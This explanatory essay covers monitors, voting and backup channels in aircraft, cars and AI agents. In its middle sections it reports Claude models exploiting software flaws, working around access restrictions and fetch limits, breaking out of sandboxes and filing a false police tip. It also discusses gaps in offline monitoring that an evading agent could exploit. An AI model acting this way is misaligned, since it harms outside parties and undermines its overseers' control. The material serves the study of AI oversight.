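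An observe-only design can meet this part of the argument if the engineer can stop the agent, using a separate machine to end its processes and cancel its access to the servers. That machine, the paging software and the engineer's connection must not depend on anything the agent can change. Otherwise, the agent could make a bad firewall change that cuts off the engineer who is supposed to reverse it.

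However, a person can't respond as fast as a circuit. A car at motorway speed covers about 30 metres every second, so a throttle monitor that paged somebody would be too slow to prevent a crash. Where harm follows within seconds, the monitor-actuator argument is decisive, and a monitor without a fast automatic response is useful only for finding out what went wrong.

When there is more time, there are good reasons to leave the monitor unable to act, because a false alarm then takes up only some of an engineer's time. If the server monitor raises five false alarms a day and the engineer spends 8 minutes on each, the company loses 40 minutes of the engineer's time. If each alarm instead stopped the agent for an hour, the company would lose five hours of the agent's work, and some stops would leave a change half finished. Littlewood and Rushby express the risk from false alarms as their rate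 multiplied by the harm each one causes, so a monitor that triggers drastic responses has to raise far fewer false alarms to keep the risk the same.

A monitor with no power over the system can't disrupt it, even when the monitor is faulty or under an attacker's control. An intruder who takes over the server monitor could hide or invent alarms, but could not use the monitor to shut down the company's agents. The monitor is also easier to change, because engineers can try a new rule on live traffic and a mistake will only produce unwanted alarms.

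Stopping a system after an alarm helps only if stopping is safer than continuing. A reactor can shut down and a server agent can usually pause, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Littlewood and Rushby consider monitors attractive for subsystems of highly redundant systems, because another subsystem can probably take over from the one that has shut down. An aircraft, for example, may have several engines and several sources of air data.

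### Failing open and failing closed

A safeguard fails open if the activity it guards continues when the safeguard breaks down, and fails closed if the activity stops. An electric lock that releases in a power cut fails open, which suits a fire exit, and one that stays locked fails closed, which suits a vault.

An observe-only monitor fails open, meaning that the agent continues unwatched if the monitor crashes. A company could change this by having a separate program pause the agent when the monitor's heartbeats stop. But a monitor crash would then interrupt the agent, and avoiding such interruptions is one of the main advantages of an observe-only design. A compromise is to withdraw the agent's permission for everything except easily reversible work until the monitor is running again.

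The company faces the same choice when the monitor works but the engineer doesn't answer. In the ten-minute example, detection takes 5 seconds and the shutdown takes 1 minute, so an automatic pause would have to begin no later than 8 minutes and 55 seconds after the alarm. A timer set to 8 minutes and 30 seconds would give an engineer who responds at the usual speed time to decide, and would still prevent the harm if the engineer were asleep. The drawback is that some false alarms will stop the agent at night. Such a pause is much simpler than automatic takeover, in which a backup system continues the work.

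With no timer, the agent continues if the engineer doesn't respond. That may be the right choice for low-stakes, reversible work, but the company should make it deliberately. A company can easily describe an agent as having human oversight even though that oversight lapses whenever someone misses a message.

### Two alarms on Airbus aircraft

Littlewood and Rushby describe two incidents in which the trouble lay largely in what followed an alarm.

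On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 (registration G-VATL) was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its four engines flamed out. The crew found the tanks supplying those engines empty and the tanks for the other two very low. The aircraft's remaining tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam.

Two Fuel Control Monitoring Computers controlled the pumping of fuel between the tanks. Despite their name, they were the operational channel. They compared their condition with each other, and the one rated healthier sent commands over the aircraft's data bus. Both had known faults, though the aircraft still met the minimum requirements for flight. The computer rated healthier had a fault that prevented it from transmitting on the bus, so the pumps never received the correct commands it calculated.

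The aircraft also had a monitor, the Fuel Data Concentrator, which measured fuel levels independently and generated a warning when they fell below a threshold. But the Flight Warning Computer, which sat between this device and the pilots, was designed to ignore the warning unless both fuel control computers had failed. One of them still counted as healthy, so the warning never reached the crew, even though it was correct.

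The official report didn't explain this design. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that it was meant to avoid false alarms, because a working fuel control computer has more sensor data than the monitor and can judge fuel levels more accurately. If so, it was a bad tradeoff, since a false alarm would probably have led the pilots to work through their standard checks for fuel faults, which is a minor burden compared with losing engines. The investigators recommended changing the logic so that the monitor could always trigger a low-fuel warning.

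Littlewood and Rushby would also have changed what the monitor measured. Low fuel in an engine's tank is a late sign that pumping has failed. A monitor that checked how fuel was distributed among the tanks could have raised an alarm quite early in the flight, and seems unlikely to raise false ones. This would have given the crew more time and the designers less reason to suppress the warning.

On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, the automatic response acted too quickly. The monitor misclassified the stalling aircraft's real roll rates as a bus fault, and an automatic reset blanked the pilots' displays.

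Because the monitor had worked as designed, proving its software correct would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that a much better test for a broken bus was available within that subsystem, and conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution. They would instead have considered a fault-tolerant bus, checksums (extra data that shows whether a message arrived intact) or a more sophisticated comparison of the available sensors.

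If the alarm had only lit a warning, the displays would have stayed on. But pilots in a stall could hardly have investigated a bus fault, so the warning might have been useless if the fault had been real. When harm comes too quickly for people to respond and a mistaken automatic response is also dangerous, neither a monitor that only warns nor one that acts automatically is enough, and the system itself needs to change. The A340 was an easier case, and an observe-only monitor suited it well because a false alarm would have done little harm and the crew could act on a warning.

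### Reviewing AI agents' transcripts

AI companies use agents for much of their internal work, including safety research and training new models. A misaligned agent could use this access to sabotage the work. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study from a GovAI fellowship, examines how companies watch for this. In offline monitoring, separate AI models read transcripts of the agents' actions after the agents have acted and flag anything suspicious. Human reviewers then read the flagged activity, judge whether it is concerning and decide on a response.

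Every step can add delay. A transcript may wait for the monitor, a flag may then wait for a reviewer, and the reviewer may need to consult somebody with the authority to stop a project. The wait for a reviewer can grow quickly once flags arrive faster than reviewers can handle them. Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 transcripts a day, the monitor flags 1% of them, and each flag takes a reviewer 10 minutes. Two reviewers working 8 hours each can handle 96 of the 100 daily flags, so the backlog grows by only four a day. If a new model doubles the share of flagged transcripts, the backlog grows by 104 a day, and after five working days a new flag waits more than a week of working time. Most flags will probably be false alarms, because serious misbehaviour is rare, and tired reviewers may begin to dismiss flags too readily.

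A company can add reviewers, make the monitor less sensitive, or add a filter between the monitor and the reviewers. A filter reduces delays but may discard real cases. When Claude Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of computing jobs, for example, a filter discarded the flags before they reached the relevant researchers.

AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents had reviewed tens of millions of interactions, and described the monitoring as real-time. OpenAI's target was to send the more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes. That is fast for an organisation of this size, but in the ten-minute example the reviewer could receive the case 20 minutes after the harm. Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly from custom or local set-ups, was unmonitored. That could still be thousands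 of interactions, and an agent trying to avoid the monitor would have a reason to work in those set-ups.

OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts written to contain harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. GovAI found that the published results don't let outsiders judge how well the whole process works. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged the synthetic attacks, but not how many of the flagged transcripts got past later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. This is weak evidence because employees may notice only the obvious cases. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about its offline monitoring.

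The study recommends that companies report four things:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that the reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also recommends that companies make their synthetic attacks resemble those a real misaligned model might make, because otherwise the second and third figures are not very informative.

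Multiplying the first three figures gives the share of attacks that lead to a response. If a company monitors 99% of its agents' work, 63% of attacks there reach a reviewer and reviewers escalate 90% of those, then about 56% of attacks lead to a response, even if the monitor flags 90% of the attacks it sees. This assumes that attacks are no more common in the unmonitored work. The time lag matters just as much, because an escalation after the harm does not prevent it. It would therefore help if companies also reported the time from detection to response, which the study's recommendations leave out.

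Slow review can still prevent later harm. After the first break-ins by Claude models came to light, Anthropic ran monitors over the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In evaluations run inside the company's sandbox tooling, the monitors found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden external resources. They did find various configuration mistakes that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems. Engineers can correct such mistakes before a model exploits them in a more harmful way, and a delay of days may be acceptable for that purpose.

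### Claude's actions on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed further incidents, in which the delay lasted months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

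One of the forms went to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a police site that collects information about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. The police didn't know until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them.

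The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The dates Fortune gives are 81 days apart, which includes both the time Anthropic took to discover the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. Better monitoring would shorten only the time to discovery, because prompt reporting also depends on a company knowing whom to contact and being willing to contact them quickly.

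An alarm after the submission could not have kept the false tip out of the records, though a blocking monitor or a test environment without access to real websites could have. But the more serious harm would have come later, if detectives had spent time on the tip or approached the victim's family about it. An alarm on the same day, followed by a phone call to the police, would probably have prevented that. Only the police could withdraw the tip from their investigation, so the response had to involve people outside the company. The tip didn't reach detectives because it was marked as spam, and Anthropic's monitoring played no part in that.

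Сизов (2026) writes in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, that Anthropic found the problems during a review of its models' activity that began in July, and that this showed how little the company knew about its software's behaviour in real time. The criticism is reasonable, since the review began in the same month as the false tip but the police heard nothing until October.

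Anthropic considers these behaviours much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. The Philadelphia case fits that description. But the assessment covers only the cases the company has found, and its first search for break-ins missed one from January.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Сизов, the access will stay off until Anthropic is confident that it can monitor and control its agents.

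Cutting off access to the live web during evaluations protects outsiders immediately, without relying on a quick alarm. It also makes the evaluations less realistic, since customers' agents will still use the live web. Anthropic will have to learn how its models behave there from simulated websites or from monitoring after release, when a late alarm may allow more harm.

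## Ways to combine a system, a monitor and a backup

A monitor checks another system's work, while a redundant channel produces a replacement for it. If a monitor reports that the server agent has listed the wrong machines, the company knows it can't use the list but still has no correct one. A second agent could draw up its own list, but if the two lists differ, the company has to find out which is right. Many designs therefore combine monitors with redundant channels.

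The parts a design needs depend on what should happen after an alarm. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) distinguishes three responses. A fail-safe response brings the system to a state of minimal risk, such as a controlled stop. A fail-degraded response lets the system continue under restrictions, such as a lower speed. A fail-operational response hands the work to another component, which must be able to do it.

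### One working channel and one alarm channel

In the monitored architecture that Littlewood and Rushby analysed for aircraft, the alarm channel either takes its own measurements or receives a copy of the working channel's signals. When it raises an alarm, other equipment ignores the working channel, so the aircraft loses that channel's function. If the alarm channel fails silently, the working channel keeps operating without protection.

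The alarm channel can be much simpler than the channel it watches because it only has to produce a verdict. Littlewood and Rushby recommend that it check properties from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole system is safe. Critical software usually meets its specification, and the mistakes are often in the specification itself, so a monitor that checked the same specification would miss them. Engineers can write such a monitor by hand and prove it correct, or use runtime-verification tools to generate it from formally stated properties.

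The monitor-actuator pattern adds a way to reset or shut down the working channel, but it still has no second channel to take over the work.

### Voting among channels

In a protection system, which shuts equipment down when danger arises, a "*k*-out-of-*n*" rule triggers the shutdown when at least *k* of the *n* channels signal for it. Two shutdown valves, one behind the other on a pipeline, form a one-out-of-two arrangement because each receives the command to close and can stop the flow alone. If one sticks open, the other still stops the flow, but if either closes by mistake, the flow stops unnecessarily.

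A two-out-of-two arrangement shuts the system down only when both channels signal for it. It ignores a false signal from one channel, but fails to act if either channel misses a real danger. A two-out-of-three arrangement tolerates one error of either kind. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives the general rule for a *k*-out-of-*n* arrangement, which can still shut the system down when up to *n* − *k* channels fail to respond and keeps it running when up to *k* − 1 channels signal for a shutdown by mistake. The two numbers add up to *n* − 1, so with a fixed number of channels, engineers can increase one kind of tolerance only by reducing the other.

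Suppose each channel misses 1 danger in 100 and calls for a needless shutdown on 1 day in 100, independently of the others. One-out-of-two misses 1 danger in 10,000 but causes a needless shutdown on about 2 days in 100. Two-out-of-two misses about 2 dangers in 100 but causes a needless shutdown on 1 day in 10,000. For two-out-of-three, both figures are about 3 in 10,000. The gains are usually smaller in practice because channels seldom fail independently.

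The consultancy Kenexis warns that a manager may prefer two-out-of-two for its low cost and few needless shutdowns, without knowing that it fails to act twice as often as a single device. Acting needlessly can be dangerous too. Lundteigen and Rausand mention the hazards of restarting a plant and of airbags deploying while someone is driving. They also point out that the two kinds of error can have different causes. A stuck actuator can prevent a valve from closing but can't make it close by mistake.

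The same rules can govern alarms. If the company pages its engineer whenever either of two monitors raises an alarm, it is using a one-out-of-two arrangement in which both monitors only observe. Rules for approving an agent's actions with several language models work similarly.

Channels can also vote on the output itself. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design, called triple modular redundancy, for a car that drives itself on motorways without human supervision. Three channels with different software each turn sensor data into a complete set of driving commands. Two identical voters, either of which can do the job alone, compare the three sets. If at least two sets are similar enough, the voters pass one of them on. If all three differ, or only two arrive and they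 disagree, the voters send nothing and the car performs a stopping manoeuvre stored in advance. If only one channel still produces commands, the voters accept them.

The voters can be simple because they need no information about the road, but without it they can't check whether the commands are safe. Two faulty channels that produce the same wrong commands outvote a correct one, and a single surviving channel can send dangerous commands unchecked. Correct channels can also disagree. For example, one may overtake a lorry while another slows down behind it. A strict test of similarity will therefore cause needless stops, and a loose one may treat a dangerous difference as agreement. Similarly, two server agents could reach the same configuration through different commands, so a voter should compare the resulting configurations instead of the text of the commands.

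### Doer, checker and fallback

A design that can judge the commands, and still has something to put in their place, needs both a monitor and a backup. In the version that Drago and colleagues model, the parts are:

- The doer, which receives sensor data and sends driving commands. If it fails, the fallback takes over.
- The fallback, which continuously prepares commands that would bring the car to a safe stop. If it fails, the doer may only carry out a stopping manoeuvre of its own.
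- The checker, which receives both sets of commands, compares them with its own model of the surroundings and sends out verdicts. If it fails, it may approve dangerous commands or reject safe ones.
- Two identical decision units, which receive the commands and the verdicts. They pass on the doer's commands unless the checker rejects them, in which case they switch to the fallback's. If one unit fails, the other continues.

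The decision units also send the checker a copy of the commands they receive, and the checker compares these with the commands it received from the doer. This detects a faulty doer that sends safe commands to the checker and different ones to the decision units. The server agent's monitor has similar protection if the tools send their records directly to it.

The fallback has less to do than a second full driving system because it only has to stop the car. Drago and colleagues still treat the doer, checker and fallback as complex parts, and account for common causes that disable two or all three at once. The design's main advantage over voting is that the checker tests whether commands are safe, so a command isn't automatically accepted when two systems make the same mistake. Because the decision units automatically act on its verdicts, the checker isn't an observe-only monitor.

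### Simplex and runtime assurance

Engineers proposed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. It has a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Such designs are also called runtime assurance. The monitor only has to check whether the safe controller could still recover from the machine's present state, not whether the untrusted controller's commands are good. A monitor for the server agent would similarly check whether a simple restore program could still undo the agent's changes.

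*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems built for neural-network controllers. In each, a hypervisor (software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines) split a single chip into two domains. The neural network ran in a "rich" domain under Linux, and the monitor and safe controller ran in a "safe" domain. Only the safe domain could control the motors, so the rich domain had to send its commands through it. A crash or an intruder in the rich domain could produce bad or late commands but could not force the machine to follow them. If the safe domain failed, however, nothing would control the motors.

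One system balanced a pole on the end of a rotating arm. Its state *x* consists of two angles and two angular speeds. Nesti and colleagues estimated the set of states from which the safe controller can bring the pole back to balance, using the ellipsoid

*x*ᵀ*Px* < 1

where *P* is a 4 × 4 matrix chosen to make the ellipsoid as large as possible within that set. The value is near 0 when the pole is close to balance, and reaches 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. There the monitor switches to the safe controller, and it returns control to the network only when the value falls below 0.1. The gap prevents rapid switching back and forth. In a test, someone pushed the pendulum and the network's commands made it less stable. The monitor switched, the safe controller restored the balance, and the network resumed.

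The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds. It also checked that the network's commands were arriving on time, because Linux doesn't guarantee when a program will finish. The control loop ran every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest complete exchange with the network took 3.98, so a slightly larger network would need faster hardware or would often miss its deadline.

The pendulum design's guarantee is also incomplete, because a single bad command could push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. To rule this out, the monitor would have to predict the next state and check that instead. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction because computing time was limited and their ellipsoid covers only some of the states from which the safe controller can recover. They never saw the problem in their experiments.

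The other system drove a small rover along a 20-metre course through a corridor. The network steered using three distances measured by a lidar, a laser sensor. The safe side capped the rover's speed at 1.5 metres per second when the rover came near an obstacle and at 1 metre per second when it came closer. If the rover came closer still, the safe side stopped it until a person allowed it to continue.

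The rover stopped in time when the researchers commanded it towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the system triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They then simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The safe side capped the rover's speed near the walls, and the rover still finished the course. They recorded no false alarms or missed failures in the rover tests.

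These results are good evidence that isolation and switching can work fast enough on small hardware. We can learn little from them about rare failures, because Nesti and colleagues describe individual runs and give no failure rates, and the simulated attack changed only one multiplier. The rover's network and monitor used the same lidar readings, so a lidar that reported obstacles as too far away would give both wrong distances. Three of the seven researchers have financial ties to the company that makes the hypervisor.

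### Comparing the arrangements

The table compares each arrangement with a single channel that has no monitor and no backup. For the three protection rules, a missed failure is a danger that triggers no shutdown, and a false alarm is a needless shutdown.

| Arrangement | Missed failures | False alarms | After one fault | Possible with observe-only monitors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working channel and alarm channel | Fewer | More | Loses either the function or its protection | Yes |
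| One-out-of-two | Far fewer | More | Still protects if one channel misses a danger, but one mistaken call causes a shutdown | Yes, if the vote only raises an alarm |
| Two-out-of-two | More | Far fewer | Ignores one mistaken call, but loses protection if one channel misses a danger | Yes, if the vote only raises an alarm |
| Two-out-of-three | Fewer | Fewer | Still protects and keeps running | Yes, if the vote only raises an alarm |
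| Three channels that vote on the output | Fewer, unless two channels make the same mistake | More, when correct channels disagree | Keeps working if the other two agree | No |
| Doer, checker and fallback | Fewer | More | Usually works long enough to stop safely | No |
| Simplex | Fewer | More | The safe controller continues if the AI fails, but not if the safe side fails | No |

An observe-only monitor suits a system that people can stop or whose work other equipment can take over. A driverless car has neither safeguard, so its monitor needs a way to switch control to a backup.

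### Guards for AI perception and action

A backup or guard also needs to know what is happening around the machine. For a self-driving car, this usually means machine learning, which engineers can't assure by conventional means. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the car's AI into two parts. The perception system turns sensor data into a "local model", a picture of the surroundings that includes the road, other vehicles and pedestrians. The action system uses this picture to plan and carry out movements. They then compare seven architectures:

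1. AI perception and AI action have no guard. Nothing is assured.
2. A conventionally engineered backup guard, which doesn't use the AI's local model, can override the AI's commands. Engineers can assure the guard, and through it the whole system.
3. An action guard checks the AI's planned actions against the AI's own local model. Engineers can verify the guard's logic but not its picture of the world, so they can't assure the system.
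4. An action guard uses the AI's local model, and a conventional backup guard stands behind it. The backup makes the system assurable, and the action guard reduces how often the backup has to intervene.
5. The action guard has its own AI perception system and its own local model. Without some comparison between the two models, neither is assured, and nor is the system.
6. Two different AI perception systems contribute to one local model, which the action system and its guard both use. The system is weakly assured.
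7. Two AI perception systems contribute to one local model with an action guard, and a conventional backup guard stands behind them. The backup makes the system assurable, and the better local model should reduce how often it has to intervene.

Bloomfield and Rushby use "weak assurance" to mean roughly enough evidence to support a failure rate of one in a thousand, compared with one in a billion for "strong assurance". Every assurable design on their list has a backup guard that does not use AI.

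Such guards can be crude. In one of their examples, a car's AI correctly identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. A middle layer that also treats the box as an unknown obstruction, but acts earlier, could change lanes and make the emergency stop unnecessary. Nuclear power stations use similar layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and an assured shutdown system acts if both fail. The limitation system can be useful without being perfect, because it avoids an expensive shutdown each time it corrects a problem.

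Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest having several backup guards for different conditions. For example, a car could use radar and emergency braking in dense traffic, and longer-range cameras and speed control on motorways. Another component would have to detect the conditions and choose the guard, and engineers would have to assure that component too.

A guard that uses the AI's local model can't correct for what the model leaves out. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the guard checks the planned movement against a model that shows an empty road and approves it. Proving the guard's logic correct doesn't help, because the error is in its input. The same happens if a guard checks the server agent's commands against the same outdated inventory the agent used.

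Such a guard can still catch some perception errors. Yang and Wang tested a monitor that read the output of a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Its rule required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of these. In one case, glare made a pedestrian vanish from the detector's output for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because it had been tracking that pedestrian.

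In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the rules and propose a new rule against labelling a real pedestrian as a statue. But a monitor on the road can apply that rule only if it has another way to tell that the object is a pedestrian, since the detector got this wrong. The detection rate was also high partly because the rule the monitor checked defined what counted as a failure. The experiment shows that a monitor can catch flickering and vanishing objects from the AI's output alone, but it needs other evidence to catch a steady, confident mistake.

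A second AI perception system can provide some of that evidence. It could use separate sensors, or it could detect objects without identifying them and keep the car well away from all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this to improve safety but see no strong way to show by how much. Some scenes are hard for any perception system. In San Francisco, a Cruise self-driving taxi once dragged a pedestrian after a human-driven car had knocked them into its path. Probably neither of two perception systems would have been trained on such a scene. Designers must also decide which system to follow when the two disagree, and acting on every disagreement would cause many false alarms.

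### The Uber crash

Combining several sensors into one picture creates new ways to fail. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its driving system reported no sensor failures.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that when the system combined sensor data, it gave priority to some sensors over others and to newer observations over older ones. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go.

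The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system labelled her a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds, the lidar's label, "other", replaced the radar's. The system treated her as a new object with no known speed and predicted that she would stay still. Over the next few seconds, the label switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and then changed to "bicycle". After each change, the system again predicted that she would stay still. When a "vehicle" or "bicycle" label lasted long enough, the system predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or a cyclist would. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

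Even then the car didn't brake at once, because Uber had programmed the system to suppress braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The delay was meant to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. The system didn't alert the operator when this second began, but only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone and looking down for most of the last six seconds, and began to steer just before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

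Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the unstable labels to poor sensor fusion. The NTSB timeline suggests that discarding the object's history did at least as much harm, because every recorded label after the radar's first one came from the lidar. If the system had kept the history, the changing labels would have mattered much less. When the system first labelled the woman a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, she was about 50 metres ahead. Even within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision.

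The car also came with a collision-avoidance system from its manufacturer, Volvo, which was designed to switch off while Uber's system was driving. This left the operator as the only backup. Leaving Volvo's system on would have given the car a safeguard that didn't depend on Uber's fused picture of the road, though Uber would have had to make sure the two systems didn't interfere with each other.

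Bloomfield and Rushby favour a method of perception that would make it harder to lose an object in this way. The system uses its existing local model to predict the next sensor readings, and corrects the model when the readings differ from the prediction, instead of building a new picture from each set of readings. A large difference triggers slower reasoning about the cause. If a car ahead disappears, for example, the system may infer that a white lorry, hard to distinguish from the clouds, is hiding it. It can then add the lorry to the model and change lanes as a precaution. Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence in this design, and would still add a conventional backup guard.

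## Why separately built channels fail together, and when reliabilities can be multiplied

Multiplying an AI agent's failure rate by its monitor's error rate gives the rate of unnoticed failures only if the two fail independently. Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s. In this method, separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification. The versions run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority's answer. Supporters hoped that teams working separately would make unrelated mistakes.

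### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this assumption statistically. They had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine write 27 versions of a Pascal program from the same specification. The program examines simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. It checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size.

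The students could use any reference book but could not discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The sets were different because a common set would have filtered out the faults that several versions shared.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. They compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the reference. They estimated that a million such inputs correspond to about 20 years of use.

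The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. To test for independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how often versions with these failure rates would fail together by chance. If the versions' failure probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ and their failures are independent, the probability that none fails on a given input is:

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

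A similar formula gives *P*₁, the probability that exactly one fails, and the probability that two or more fail is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts this at about 127 joint failures over a million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed at once. That total was about 100 standard deviations above the predicted number, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

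About half of the 45 faults involved two or more versions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results at the program's limited precision. Other programmers tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake caused one version to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

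Voting still helped. Single versions failed on an average of 700 inputs in a million, and groups of three that voted failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, groups of three would have failed on only about one input in a million.

### The objections and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three former students. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes the method as a controlled process that requires diversity, isolates the teams and sets rules for communication between them. The critics argued that the 1986 experiment had instead tested casual classroom programming. They thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few and the problem was too small for the versions to differ much. They also pointed to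 a UCLA experiment with six versions in six languages, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that they had followed the published definition of the method, and that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests. Their versions also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The UCLA experiment's Pascal program had 1,288 lines and Knight and Leveson's averaged 554, so both were small by industrial standards. UCLA's specification was longer largely because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate values, which left programmers less freedom to differ.

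Their most important point was that counting identical faults can't show whether programs fail independently. Many joint failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. The UCLA researchers had also published no failure rates that would let anyone check for independence.

A later experiment led by NASA also supports Knight and Leveson, who report that its versions did not fail independently either. Four universities produced 20 versions using a method close to UCLA's, and John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the team. Single versions failed on an average of 6 inputs in 1,000, and groups of three on 2 in 10,000.

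The critics were partly right about testing. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* also examined 20 versions and found that fewer than 12% of the 61 faults were correlated. Shared faults affected as many as 14 versions, but most were trivial and proper testing would easily have found them. Only two shared faults were difficult, and ambiguities in the specification caused both. But Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. Better testing probably removes many shared faults, but none of these experiments shows that the remaining failures are independent.

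One of the former students, Mark Joseph, objected to the definition of failure because, if two of three versions give different wrong answers, no wrong answer wins the vote. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. They are right about a system that must keep working. But if people can safely stop the system, disagreement between channels can raise an alarm, so different wrong answers are much less dangerous than identical ones.

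### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The 69 attempts combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance tests. Of those 48 versions, 27 never failed on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

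Most of the failing versions contained the same geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The answer depends on the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points form an obtuse triangle, that circle is larger than the smallest enclosing circle, so the program may wrongly report that the points don't fit.

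Changing the programming language did not prevent the mistake. If the Rust versions had failed independently, about 5 joint failures would have been expected among them, but there were 419. There were also 419 among the Python versions and 419 among the Pascal versions. Many pairs of versions from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. They regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful, but much of the improvement comes from outvoting one version that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 versions averaged about 173 failures each, so voting helped them much less. If two versions in a group share the circle mistake, the third can't outvote them.

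### Why some inputs cause joint failures

Programs with different faults can still fail together if some inputs are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee modeled this mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). Of all the programs that programmers might write from a specification, θ(*x*) is the share that fail on input *x*. Later writers call θ the difficulty function.

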